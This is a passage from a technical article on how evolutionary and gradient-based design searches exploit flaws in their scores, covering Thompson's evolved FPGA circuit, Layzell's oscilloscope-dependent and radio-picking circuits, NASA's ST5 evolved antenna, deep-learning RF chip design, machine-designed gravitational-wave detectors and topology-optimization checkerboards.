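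The timing is harder to explain. The circuit responds to the length of the high part of each wave, yet within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, its loops settle into a fixed state and stay there. When the input drops again, the output is correct within 200 nanoseconds, even though the circuit showed no activity during the interval it apparently measured. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Jon Bird of Sussex and Paul Layzell, by then at Hewlett-Packard, attribute this to a subtle analogue property of the chip. They suggest parasitic capacitance, the small, unintended ability of wires and transistors to store charge. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect.

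A circuit that keeps time by the natural behaviour of its parts will change with temperature. During evolution, the chip's case was at 31.2 °C, give or take 5 degrees. At 31.2 °C the output was a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz, which left a comfortable margin for both the 10 kHz and 1 kHz tones. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop briefly to zero. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C, less than three degrees below the lowest temperature during evolution, by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone began to jump briefly to 5 volts. Thompson thought that the circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range it had evolved in, and that nobody could reasonably expect more.

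Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations there, the search had recovered perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit also got worse, but another one worked perfectly.

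Later accounts tend to exaggerate this result. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, writes that the circuit failed to work in another area of the chip, although the loss was only 7%. Still, Thompson imagined using a circuit like this to decode data sent over a telephone line, and a part that sometimes gives the wrong answer would be unacceptable for that use.

### The oscillators and the radio

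Layzell built a test board because the inside of an FPGA is hard to probe. His evolvable motherboard had about 1,500 programmable switches that could connect plug-in components in almost any arrangement, and an experimenter could measure the voltage at any point. He used it to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a regular wave without any input. The search could use ten transistors and no capacitors, and the target frequency was 25 kHz.

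The obvious score would reward only oscillation, but a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so the search would have nothing to build on. Layzell confirmed this in preliminary experiments. He therefore rewarded any output at all, even noise. As Bird and Layzell give it, the score was

$$F = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60\ \text{Hz},\\[2mm] a & \text{if } f \le 60\ \text{Hz}. \end{cases}$$

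Here $a$ is the amplitude of the output, $f$ is its average frequency over 20 readings taken within 2 milliseconds, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of those readings, and $k$ is a constant of the measuring device. The ratio $f_{\min}/f_{\max}$ rewards a steady frequency. Layzell foresaw that a circuit might score by picking up an outside signal instead of oscillating, so he set the 60 Hz limit to exclude the most obvious source, the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity.

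Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, producing oscillators within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell say these were the first oscillators evolved on hardware to reach their target.

Some of the other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. They were apparently amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which held steady enough for 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The motherboard's copper tracks served as an aerial, connected to an open switch whose resistance of at least 100 million ohms let the circuit respond to very weak signals. In many of these circuits, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close and fell again if that person was earthed.

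The measuring device registered a frequency for any signal above 10 millivolts, so these circuits' signals were barely strong enough to count. A higher threshold or a longer measurement might have excluded them, but might also have discarded the weak early circuits that the search needed. Accounts of the experiment rarely mention the ten oscillators that worked. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) presents the story as one of cheating and quotes Layzell describing his reaction as "a mixture of respect and humor".

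When Layzell replaced the transistors with others of the same type, the oscillators' frequency changed by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the parasitic capacitance he expected in the circuit did not oscillate. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite good power supplies and heavy filtering. After Layzell loaded the same design again, it worked whether the iron was on or off, but only if the program set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell think the circuit needed some starting condition, such as a stored charge, which a tiny disturbance in the power supply could destroy.

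The circuit that needed an oscilloscope came from an earlier, simpler experiment in which Layzell was evolving a NOT gate, whose output should be high when its input is low and low when its input is high. After about 2,500 generations, he had a gate that behaved almost perfectly even though it lacked the connection to the 0-volt line that it should have needed. The current was returning through the oscilloscope he was using to observe the circuit, which has a resistance of 10 million ohms. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. He had meant the oscilloscope only for observation, but the search had scored the circuit with it attached. Unlike the oscillators, the gate scored almost the same with other transistors, and it worked in a simulation once the simulation included a resistor in place of the oscilloscope.

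### What the scores left out

An engineer would expect a circuit to work on every copy of a chip, over a reasonable range of temperatures and regardless of nearby equipment, and would want to be able to analyse it, but the scores measured none of this.

Human designers use extra parts to make a circuit work with different copies of the same component. Layzell gives the example of the BC109, a common transistor whose current gain is typically 350 but can be anywhere from 200 to 800. A designer who knows the gain of a particular transistor can build an amplifier with only two external resistors, but it fails with a different transistor. The standard design needs about four times as many external components and works with any BC109 whose gain is above a minimum. Thompson claims that his 32 cells use significantly less silicon than a human designer would need. That may be true, but a human designer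 would normally have to make the circuit work on every chip of that type, so some of the saving probably comes from solving an easier problem.

The same goes for temperature. According to Layzell, most commercial chips work at temperatures up to about 60 degrees above or below normal. Engineers achieve this by combining parts whose errors cancel as they warm up, or by dividing down the signal from a quartz crystal, whose frequency hardly changes with temperature. Thompson's circuit had no quartz crystal, and its score didn't depend on whether its parts' errors cancelled outside the 10-degree range it was exposed to.

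Interference from nearby equipment is different, because an experimenter can often remove it. A metal case might well have silenced the radio, and Layzell could have unplugged the oscilloscope during scoring. But he would have had to suspect the oscilloscope first, and no one could have told from the output that the scores were high for the wrong reason.

Analysis is the hardest of these to put into a score. Human designers divide a system into parts they can understand and restrict how the parts affect each other, then do the same at a larger scale. Thompson points out that a person designing his circuit on paper would need equations for every interaction between the pieces of metal and silicon. Without an analysis, a buyer has only the tests, and a five-second test can't reveal a fault that appears after a week. Later tests of Thompson's circuit showed that the logic returns to the same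 fixed state during every high half of the input wave, so it is very unlikely to drift slowly into some other behaviour, even though nobody knows exactly how the circuit keeps time.

Thompson removed the usual design rules on purpose, to see what the silicon could do without them, and he raised the question of other chips himself. In this respect, his experiment resembles the 1990 lens puzzle.

### Scoring on several chips

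As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at once. The chips would come from different manufacturing batches to make them as unlike each other as possible. Electric heat pumps would hold them at different temperatures, and their supply voltages would vary within the permitted range. A candidate's score would depend on how well it performed on all of them. Because the chips would work in parallel, the search would take no longer than before.

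This is the multi-point scoring that Drela used for airfoils, applied to hardware. Layzell thought it was the only practical way to get a wide temperature range without imposing design rules. Heating and cooling a single chip during each test would take far too long, and the packaging would not survive it. But he worried that the requirement might be too restrictive, since an effect that works on only one chip can't contribute to the score on the other nine. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, describes the same trade-off, in which constraints can make the circuits more robust but sacrifice any advantage that comes from unconventional design.

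Thompson did not promise success, because ten chips cannot cover every combination of conditions. A circuit could in principle adapt to each chip separately, much as Drela's airfoils developed bumps. He hoped that a general solution would be easier to find than a collection of chip-specific ones.

He pursued the idea in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), using an apparatus he called the Evolvatron. He and Layzell then returned to the 1 and 10 kHz tones in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000), this time requiring robustness. Four years later, a group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory still observed that evolved designs do not normally work outside the narrow conditions in which they evolved.

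As another remedy, Layzell suggests that a manufacturer could use a whole population instead of a single design. One of his later NOT gates used eight transistors, and removing any of them made it fail. But whichever transistor he removed, at least one other member of the same population still scored more than 75% of the maximum. Thompson had seen much the same when he moved his circuits to a new region. With this approach, someone would have to test each chip to find the member that suits it, and a circuit scoring 75% would still not be good enough to sell.

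### Mixing simulation and hardware

Circuits that the group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory evolved on a programmable chip did not always work in simulation, and those evolved in simulation did not always work on the chip. In *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues describe a response called mixtrinsic evolution. The program can score every candidate in both software and hardware and combine the results, or it can assign each candidate to one or the other at random, so that designs that do badly in either disappear over many generations.

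Scoring designs both in simulation and on the chip eliminates those that exploit a simulator error or a quirk of the chip, because they fail in one of the two. This mixed scoring would have eliminated Thompson's circuit, which never worked in simulation, so it rules out the kind of discovery he was looking for. It would not have eliminated reliance on the oscilloscope if the experimenter had also put one in the simulation.

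The group wanted circuits that a factory could make as permanent chips, but mixed scoring in its original form needs a reconfigurable chip. They therefore extended it to mixtures of software models, and to different kinds of test on the same model. Their account mostly lists requirements that human designers take for granted but that have to be included explicitly in the score. One evolved NAND gate gave correct answers when its inputs changed every few microseconds and wrong ones when they changed over seconds, because it depended on charge that leaked away in the meantime. The designers had assumed that a logic gate would work at any speed up to its limit. An OR gate did well when the inputs followed the order used in its tests but responded very slowly to some other changes. An AND gate worked when driving a fixed load, but its output voltage deteriorated when it had to drive a copy of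 itself, and logic gates mostly drive other gates.

Each fault led to a new test or a restriction. The group had the program test every input change that affected the output, and extended the simulated time to 1.5 seconds. It also let the program connect inputs only to transistors' control terminals, so that the circuit would draw little current from the gate before it. In the group's experiments, this last rule, which came from the designers' knowledge, also cut the time to evolve gates that work in chains by almost a factor of ten.

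The search produced a small gate that switches between two logical functions, NAND and NOR, when its supply voltage changes between 1.8 and 3.3 volts. No conventional design existed for this. Stoica and colleagues had the gate made in silicon, and its measured behaviour agreed well with the simulation. They call it the first evolved circuit design to be proven in a custom-made chip. The gate tolerated 10% changes in supply voltage and worked at −20 and 200 °C, although the search had scored every candidate at a single temperature.

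A simulator did all the scoring for this gate, which may partly explain why it was portable. The simulator modelled a typical transistor from the factory, without the peculiarities of any one chip, so the search could not exploit them. Thompson's hardware tests gave the search access to all the peculiarities of one real chip.

### Repeats on modern chips

For nearly two decades, few people could repeat Thompson's experiment because Xilinx had discontinued the XC6200 series and manufacturers had stopped publishing the format of the bits that configure their chips. Independent engineers eventually worked out the format for a cheap chip, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter then used that chip to evolve circuits without a clock (*Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, 2021).

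They first loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model. It ran at 9.503, 9.912, 9.538 and 9.365 MHz, so the fastest was almost 6% faster than the slowest. Any circuit that uses the chip's own delays to keep time starts with this much variation between copies.

Then they evolved an oscillator of their own. Its score depended on how close the number of pulses in one second came to a target. After 100 generations, the best circuit met the target, but its output was a high voltage with dips at irregular intervals, and repeated measurements strayed by as much as 100 pulses a second. The score counted the pulses and did not require even spacing. (Whitley and colleagues offer other possible explanations too, including the small size of the features on modern chips.)

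On two other chips of the same model, this circuit produced no measurable output, and on a third it ran at a very different frequency, around 30 kHz. When the team heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, and it recovered as the chip cooled. After they refrigerated the chip at 7 °C, the output took several minutes to appear. The experiment covered one circuit on four chips and scored it on only one, so it does not test Thompson's multi-chip remedy. It does show that the original results were not peculiar to a discontinued chip. At the time, the team was still working on a repeat of the tone discriminator.

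If a circuit can't tolerate a change in its surroundings, a machine could also evolve a new one after the change. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes a proposal to do this for spacecraft electronics, which may have to work below −220 °C or above 470 °C. When heat or cold degrades a circuit, the spacecraft would search again for a configuration that works under the new conditions. Thompson's population took 100 generations to adapt to a new region of the chip, which suggests that this can be quick when the population is already close to a solution. But as Layzell noted of adaptive hardware in general, a system that has to run continuously can't stop to try new designs, most of which will be worse than the current one.

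## Evolved antennas and later machine-designed instruments

On 22 March 2006, NASA launched the three small satellites of Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission to test new equipment and study the Earth's magnetosphere. Each satellite carried a bent-wire antenna that an evolutionary algorithm had designed in simulation. The antenna passed its tests and flew, so this case is mainly a success. The team designed it in two rounds and changed the search between them for several reasons, only one of which was a change in the mission.

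### What the antenna had to do

The Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University won the contract to design the antennas in the conventional way. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes a parallel effort at NASA's Ames Research Center, independent of the contractor.

The antenna had to transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at about 7,209 MHz. It had to measure at most 15.24 cm (six inches) in diameter and height, weigh less than 165 grams and match a 50-ohm cable.

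ST5 also required a gain of at least 0 dBic in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from the zenith, the direction straight out from the satellite's face. Gain compares an antenna's signal in one direction with that of an imaginary antenna that radiates equally in all directions. It is measured here in dBic, a decibel scale for waves whose electric field rotates as they travel. Zero means the signal is equal to the imaginary antenna's, and every additional 3 dBic roughly doubles the power.

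The other requirement was about reflections. Where a cable meets an antenna, part of the signal bounces back, and the two waves together produce high and low voltages along the cable. The standing-wave ratio $s$ is the highest voltage divided by the lowest, and the share of the power that bounces back is

$$\left(\frac{s-1}{s+1}\right)^2 .$$

A perfectly matched antenna has a voltage standing wave ratio of 1. ST5 allowed up to 1.2 when transmitting and 1.5 when receiving, so reflection would lose at most 0.8% and 4% of the power, respectively.

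### How the program built and tested an arm

Based on earlier work on wire antennas, the team decided in advance that the antenna would have four identical arms around a vertical axis, so they only had to search for the design of one arm.

It described the arm as a set of construction steps in a small language based on LOGO, in which children draw by steering a "turtle". One command adds a wire of a given length and radius in the current direction. Three others rotate that direction about the x, y or z axis. Construction begins at the top of a vertical feed wire 0.4 cm long. The commands form a tree, and the wire branches wherever the tree does. The program then makes three copies of the finished arm and rotates them by 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

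Mutation could change any of these steps, and the resulting programs were untidy. The best design of this kind, ST5-3-10, had only one branch in each arm, but its construction program contained runs of up to a dozen turns where two would have been enough. A second algorithm used no branches and stored the coordinates of each bend, so an arm with four straight segments needed twelve numbers.

The simulator was NEC4, a program that computes the fields around wire antennas. The satellite's body was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, which made it slow to simulate, so the team replaced it with an infinite flat sheet of metal during the search. They then checked the best designs on a plate the size and shape of the satellite's top.

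The branching algorithm also scored each antenna several times, with small random errors in the joint angles and wire radii, and kept the worst result. The same worst-case scoring would have helped with the evolved imaging lens. As a side effect, the antennas tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

### A score that stops at the target

The branching algorithm minimised a product of three terms,

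$$F = V \times G \times O .$$

The first, $V$, is the product of two adjusted standing-wave ratios, one for each frequency. For transmission, the program replaced the simulated ratio $v$ with

$$v' = \begin{cases} v + 2\,(v-1.15) & \text{if } v > 1.15,\\ v & \text{if } 1.1 < v \le 1.15,\\ 1.1 & \text{if } v \le 1.1. \end{cases}$$

For reception, 1.25 took the place of 1.15. The other two terms depend on the gain $g$ in 792 directions, spaced 5 degrees apart, from 40 to 90 degrees from the zenith and all the way round:

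$$G = 1 + 0.1\sum \max(0,\; 0.5 - g), \qquad O = 1 + 0.1\,n .$$

Here $n$ is the number of directions with a gain below 0.01 dBic. $G$ measures the total shortfall, and $O$ adds a fixed penalty for each direction that fails.

The targets are stricter than the written requirements. The gain target is 0.5 dBic instead of the required 0, to allow for simulator errors, and the heavy penalty on reflections begins at 1.15 instead of 1.2. The score stops improving once an antenna is comfortably past the targets. The lowest possible score is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and every antenna that reaches all the targets gets it.

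Better matching would have gained little, since only 0.2% of the power is reflected at a ratio of 1.1. Because the score is a product, an improvement in one term can offset a failure in another. If the score had kept rewarding lower ratios down to 1, an antenna with a perfect match and a gain of −0.4 dBic in one direction would have scored 1 × 1.09 × 1.1 = 1.199. It would have beaten an antenna with ratios of 1.1 that met every requirement, despite failing the gain requirement itself. With the cut-off, it scores 1.45 and ranks below that antenna.

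Gagné's lens search had no such cut-off. A cut-off would have stopped rewarding thicker glass once the image was good enough, but it wouldn't have excluded thick lenses, because all designs past the target score the same, practical or not. Setting a cut-off also requires knowing how good the image needs to be.

Besides the required gain, the ST5 mission had a "desired" pattern that rose to 2 dBic at 80 degrees from the zenith and 4 dBic at 90. The evolutionary score gave no credit for matching it. The contractor's engineers aimed for the desired pattern with a quadrifilar helix, an antenna of four wires wound in a spiral. This antenna did not strictly meet the required pattern, but according to Lohn and colleagues, the mission managers accepted it. They were thus willing to relax a written requirement to get more of something they had only called desirable.

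Lohn, Hornby and Linden later entered the evolved antenna in a competition for results that match human work, citing the helix's failure to meet the requirements as evidence in their favour. The claim is true but leaves out the managers' preference.

### What changed before the flight

The first evolved antennas were already in flight-qualification testing when the requirements changed, according to a NASA summary, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*. Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2005) explain in *Rapid Re-evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* that the satellites were now going into a much lower orbit, so the antenna also needed gain near the zenith.

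No antenna with four identical arms on a single feed wire can provide this. A current doesn't radiate along its own direction, so only its horizontal part contributes to the signal sent straight up. Let $\mathbf{J}$ be the horizontal current at some point on one arm, and let $R$ stand for a turn of 90 degrees. The matching points on the four arms are at the same height and carry their currents in step, so straight up their signals add to

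$$\mathbf{J} + R\mathbf{J} + R^2\mathbf{J} + R^3\mathbf{J} = \mathbf{J} + R\mathbf{J} - \mathbf{J} - R\mathbf{J} = 0,$$

because two turns of 90 degrees reverse a vector. Each arm cancels the one opposite, whatever shape the search gives them. The team had to give up the symmetry and evolve a single arm.

This requirement was new, not one the team had overlooked in the first search. The team knew in 2003 that the gain fell steeply within about 20 degrees of the zenith, and they were right to accept that for the original orbit.

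The other two changes addressed things people had wanted all along, one of which was ease of manufacture. Branching arms were hard to make precisely, and even in 2003 the team called ST5-3-10 slightly difficult to build without machines for bending and soldering wire. The random errors in the score did not solve this, because the team modeled manufacturing errors as the same size for every shape. The team removed branching from the second search. This is stronger than a penalty, because a branching design could still make up for a penalty with better gain.

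The second was an even signal. The satellites spin, so a ground station sees the antenna from every side in turn. If the gain varies around the antenna, the signal rises and falls with each rotation. The team added a term to the score that rewarded a smooth pattern. In the first round, they had listed small ripples among the advantages of ST5-3-10, although the score did not reward them. Symmetry is the likely explanation. A four-arm antenna has the same gain every 90 degrees, which limits how uneven it can be. A single arm has no such limit, so the team probably lost this benefit when they dropped the four arms to meet the new requirement.

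Within a month of the change, the team had evolved, built and tested two new antennas, and NASA approved one for the flight. Most of the software stayed the same. "We told the computer program what performance the antenna should have," Lohn said in a NASA release that SpaceNews carried, though the team had not initially specified the requirements about branches and ripples.

### How well the antennas worked

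The team estimated that designing and building the first prototype of ST5-3-10 took three person-months, compared with five for the helix. ST5-3-10 also needed no matching network or phasing circuit, both of which the helix required.

Lohn and colleagues describe the prototype as fully compliant, although its measured standing-wave ratio was slightly over the limit. They attributed the excess to the test equipment and predicted that proper matching would bring the ratio within the limit.

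Each satellite carried two antennas, so the team also measured them in pairs. Two helices reached an efficiency of 38%, one helix with one evolved antenna reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%. Efficiency normally means the share of supplied power that an antenna radiates, and some of the difference may come from losses in the helix's extra circuitry. According to William Langdon's bibliography entry for Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, NASA flew both kinds, so the satellites probably had the mixed pair.

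The team's claims became slightly stronger over time. The competition entry calls the first evolved antennas "comparable in performance" to the helix, while Hornby and colleagues say both outperformed it. The efficiency figures support the later claim, but the helix was better suited to the desired pattern near the horizon, so which design was better depends on which directions matter. An evolved antenna that was at least competitive with the helix did go into space, and the team believes it was the first computer-evolved hardware to do so.

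### Radio chips designed with deep learning

A chip for signals at tens of gigahertz depends heavily on the shapes of its metal parts, which guide, split and combine the waves. Designers normally choose a standard shape and adjust its dimensions. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University instead divides the surface into small squares and uses a program to select which ones get metal. Even a grid of 10 by 10 squares allows $2^{100}$ patterns, or about $10^{30}$.

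An engineer specifies what the structure should do to signals at each of its ports, the points where it connects to the rest of the circuit. These numbers are the scattering parameters,

$$S_{ij} = \frac{b_i}{a_j},$$

where $a_j$ is the wave entering port $j$ and $b_i$ is the wave leaving port $i$ as a result. (The size of $S_{11}$ gives the share of the wave that bounces back at the first port, so it contains the same information as ST5's standing-wave ratio.) The program looks for a pattern whose scattering parameters match the target.

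Fully simulating every candidate would take too long, so *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas* (Karahan, Shao and Sengupta) uses a neural network trained to predict how a pattern will behave. In December 2024, *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues) extended the approach to complete broadband circuits. Karahan and colleagues say the approach produces designs in minutes. One amplifier in *IMS Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits* (2024) covers 23.6 to 37.3 GHz, a bandwidth of almost half its middle frequency.

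The work produced real chips, and a photograph in SciTechDaily shows one in the Princeton laboratory. Real chips matter because the neural network only approximates another simulator. It is probably least accurate for patterns unlike those it was trained on, and a search for unusual patterns will tend to lead to such patterns. Electronics For You's *AI-Driven Design of Advanced Wireless Chips* reports Sengupta as saying that the program produces some faulty arrangements along with the efficient ones, and that people still have to catch them.

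He also said of the good ones, in a Princeton news release that SciTechDaily reprinted, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Engineers understand such a chip in the sense that they can simulate and measure it, but they can't point to a piece of the metal and say what it is for. An engineer who wants a slightly different frequency knows which part of a standard design to change, but with one of these chips the practical course is to run the program again.

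The program describes a chip in a way that meets some requirements before scoring starts. A chip factory can print this kind of pattern of squares on one metal layer, so the search has fewer ways to propose an impossible design than a search over lens thicknesses. This also narrows the range of possible designs. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026) criticizes earlier methods of this type for handling only one layer, with no vertical connections and no detail finer than a square, and describes them as unsuitable for practical circuit boards. These methods also require a value for every scattering parameter, including those that the engineer doesn't care about.

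USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) makes the same point about the single layer while promoting a competing method. That method needs no training examples and searches among as many as $10^{324}$ layouts for one component. Adding layers will allow better circuits but will presumably bring back some manufacturing problems that a single layer avoids.

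### Gravitational-wave detectors

LIGO, a pair of observatories in the United States, detects gravitational waves by comparing the lengths of two 4-kilometre arms with laser light. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a search for better layouts of the lasers and mirrors. The final version appeared in *Physical Review X* in 2025.

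They began with a grid of cells, each containing a beamsplitter (a partly reflecting mirror that divides a beam) surrounded by four mirrors. The program, Urania, can make any mirror fully transparent, which amounts to removing it, so choosing a layout means adjusting numbers, up to 187 for a three-by-three grid. Urania, which press accounts call an AI, runs a thousand gradient searches in parallel, each starting from a promising earlier design with a little noise added.

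The score was based on the detector's noise divided by its response to a passing wave. If $N(f)$ is this ratio at frequency $f$, the program in effect minimised

$$\int_{f_0}^{f_1} \log N(f)\,df + \alpha P_{\text{damage}} + \beta P_{\text{bleach}} .$$

The two penalties rise steeply when too much light passes through an optical element or reaches a detector. Well below the limits they are almost flat, so, as with the ST5 antenna, the search gains almost nothing by reducing the power further.

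Urania computed the integral from 100 frequencies. With fewer, it placed very narrow resonances exactly at the tested frequencies, and the detector would have performed much worse between them. Drela's airfoils similarly had bumps that helped only at the tested conditions. He proposed that the number of test conditions should grow with the number of design variables. This case roughly fits his proposal, since 100 frequencies were apparently enough for 187 variables, but the group did not test the relationship.

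Krenn and colleagues compared their results with LIGO Voyager, a proposed next-generation detector. For a fair comparison, they first used a program to tune Voyager's settings for each range of frequencies. They still found 50 better layouts (their breakdown adds up to 59). The best one for signals from the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 ($4.1^3$) times the volume of space and should record about 69 times as many events.

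These comparisons leave out thermal noise, the constant tiny movement of the mirrors' coatings due to heat. The group calculated this noise for simplified versions of the best designs and found it "unacceptably high" in those with short cavities (the spaces in which light bounces between mirrors). A short cavity has a smaller spot of light on each mirror, which averages out less of the movement. The group then raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again.

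The simulator modelled the effects it included correctly, but it left out thermal noise, which everyone who works on LIGO knows about. The repair set a single limit on a length instead of adding a fuller calculation, and the same kind of repair would have fixed the 20-metre lens. It was only partial, because the general-purpose design still needs better mirror coatings to deliver its full improvement at low frequencies.

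The score left out other practical problems too. Some designs need two separate lasers synchronized more precisely than may be possible today, although splitting one laser might work instead. Others use 10-gram mirrors in light so strong that the mirrors would be hard to keep cold. The score also left out manufacturing errors. When the group randomly changed all the parameters by up to 0.1% and then readjusted the lasers, the designs clearly lost sensitivity, though the group did not consider the loss unreasonable. They suggest including such errors in a future search.

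The experts only partly understood the designs. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari said the first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people". The group simplified them by setting each mirror to its highest or lowest transparency and keeping the change if the sensitivity barely fell, much as Thompson had found the working cells in his circuit. For the neutron-star design, they gave up half the sensitivity for a simpler layout.

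After months of work, the researchers could explain several of the designs. One sends the light through an extra three-kilometre loop before it reaches the detector, which probably reduces quantum noise by a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier. But many of the other tricks remain "completely alien" to the researchers, according to *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light.

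Nobody has built one of these detectors. Adhikari told Quanta that the ideas would have made the existing LIGO 10 or 15% more sensitive, a much smaller gain than the factors in the paper. The two figures measure different things, since the paper's factors apply to selected frequencies and leave out part of the noise, but his is the better guide to what an observatory might have gained in practice.

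The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time, mostly for simulation. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) replaces the slow simulator with a neural network. This creates the same risk as at Princeton, so someone would need to check the best designs with the original simulator.

Krenn's student Sören Arlt used a related program to design a much smaller experiment, which would entangle two particles of light that had never interacted. Measuring one entangled particle gives information about the other. The result looked nothing like the standard experiment from 1993, and Krenn was sure it was wrong. His group worked through the mathematics and found that it was correct, and simpler than the original. In December 2024, a team under Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built it and that it worked.

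## Topology-optimized parts that cannot be manufactured

The ST5 antenna team dropped branching arms from its second search because they were hard to make. Nearly every design in topology optimization has a similar manufacturing problem. The antenna search could only bend and join wires, whereas topology optimization can put metal or a hole anywhere in a given space, and no workshop can make most of the resulting shapes. Engineers have spent about thirty years finding ways to keep the search from producing them. A few of these shapes score well only because of a simulator error, but many would be as stiff as predicted if anyone could make them.

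### The standard problem

Ferrari and Sigmund (2020), in *A new generation 99 line Matlab code for compliance Topology Optimization*, fit a complete program into 99 lines. An engineer gives it a block of space, the loads and the supports. The program divides the space into small equal squares, or cubes in three dimensions, called elements. Each element $e$ has a density $x_e$ between 0 (void) and 1 (solid). The program then solves

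$$\min_x\; c=\mathbf f^{T}\mathbf u \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf K(x)\,\mathbf u=\mathbf f, \qquad \frac1m\sum_{e=1}^{m}x_e\le v .$$

Here $\mathbf f$ lists the loads, $\mathbf u$ lists the displacements they cause, and $\mathbf K$ combines the stiffness of all $m$ elements. The number $v$ is the share of the space that material may fill. The score $c$, called the compliance, is the work the loads do as the structure deforms, so a lower score means a stiffer structure.

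The stiffness of an element depends on the cube of its density:

$$E(x_e)=E_{\min}+x_e^{3}\,(E_0-E_{\min}),$$

where $E_0$ is the stiffness of the solid material. $E_{\min}$ is a tiny stiffness that void elements keep so that the equations remain solvable.

An element at half density weighs half as much as a solid one but has only $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, of its stiffness. Two of them weigh the same as one solid element and together have a quarter of its stiffness. The program can therefore usually make a part stiffer for the same weight by concentrating the material in some elements and emptying others. It allows intermediate densities because a gradient-based search needs variables it can change in small steps, not because the finished part should contain half-density steel.

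The engineer can also fix some elements as solid or void, for example to keep a road surface or leave room for a bolt. Nothing else in this problem refers to how the part will be made.

### One iteration

The program usually starts with the same density everywhere. It assembles $\mathbf K$ and solves $\mathbf K\mathbf u=\mathbf f$ to find how the structure deforms, which takes most of the computing time in large problems. It then calculates how much a little more material in each element would change the compliance:

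$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_e}=-3x_e^{2}\,(E_0-E_{\min})\;\mathbf u_e^{T}\mathbf k_0\,\mathbf u_e .$$

Here $\mathbf u_e$ contains the displacements of the element's corners, and $\mathbf k_0$ is the stiffness matrix of an element of unit stiffness. The result is never positive, because extra material can't make the structure less stiff in this model. Its magnitude is largest where material is already dense and deforms the most.

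The program next updates every density by

$$x_e^{\text{new}}=x_e\sqrt{\frac{-\,\partial c/\partial x_e}{\lambda\;\partial V/\partial x_e}},$$

where $V$ is the volume of material and $\lambda$ works like a price for it. Suppose that an element has a density of 0.3 and reduces compliance by four times the price of its material. The formula doubles its density to 0.6, but a limit on the change per step, say 0.2, holds it to 0.5. An element that earns only a quarter of the price drops to 0.15. The program raises or lowers $\lambda$ until the total volume is right, then begins again with the new densities.

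One simulation gives the gradient for every element, so a topology optimization with a billion density variables can finish in a few hundred iterations. Gagné's lens search needed a ray trace for each of its 437,500 offspring designs.

### Checkerboards

Early programs often filled parts of the design with a checkerboard of solid and empty squares. Some researchers thought this pattern was an optimal microstructure, but by 1995 Díaz and Sigmund had traced it to an error in the simulation (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998, *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*).

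The solid squares in a checkerboard touch only at their corners. In the simplest finite-element model, each element has four corner points, and elements that share a corner can pass any force through it. When the checkerboard stretches evenly, the two solid squares at each corner pull on it with equal and opposite forces. The model therefore gives the checkerboard exactly the average stiffness of its solid and empty squares. That is half the stiffness of solid material at half the weight, and four times the stiffness of the same material spread out at half density.

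No real sheet can be this stiff. A sheet that is missing half its area and is equally stiff in every direction can have at most 25% of the solid sheet's stiffness, a theoretical limit called the Hashin–Shtrikman bound. An actual checkerboard would have almost none, because its solid squares touch only at their corners, where there is no material to carry the load.

Elements with eight or nine points instead of four describe checkerboard patterns more accurately, but they take much more computing time and don't always prevent them. In one example that Sigmund and Petersson cite, they prevented checkerboards only if the power in the stiffness formula was below 2.29, and the usual power is 3. Many commercial programs instead smoothed the final picture, which Sigmund and Petersson advise against because it ignores the cause.

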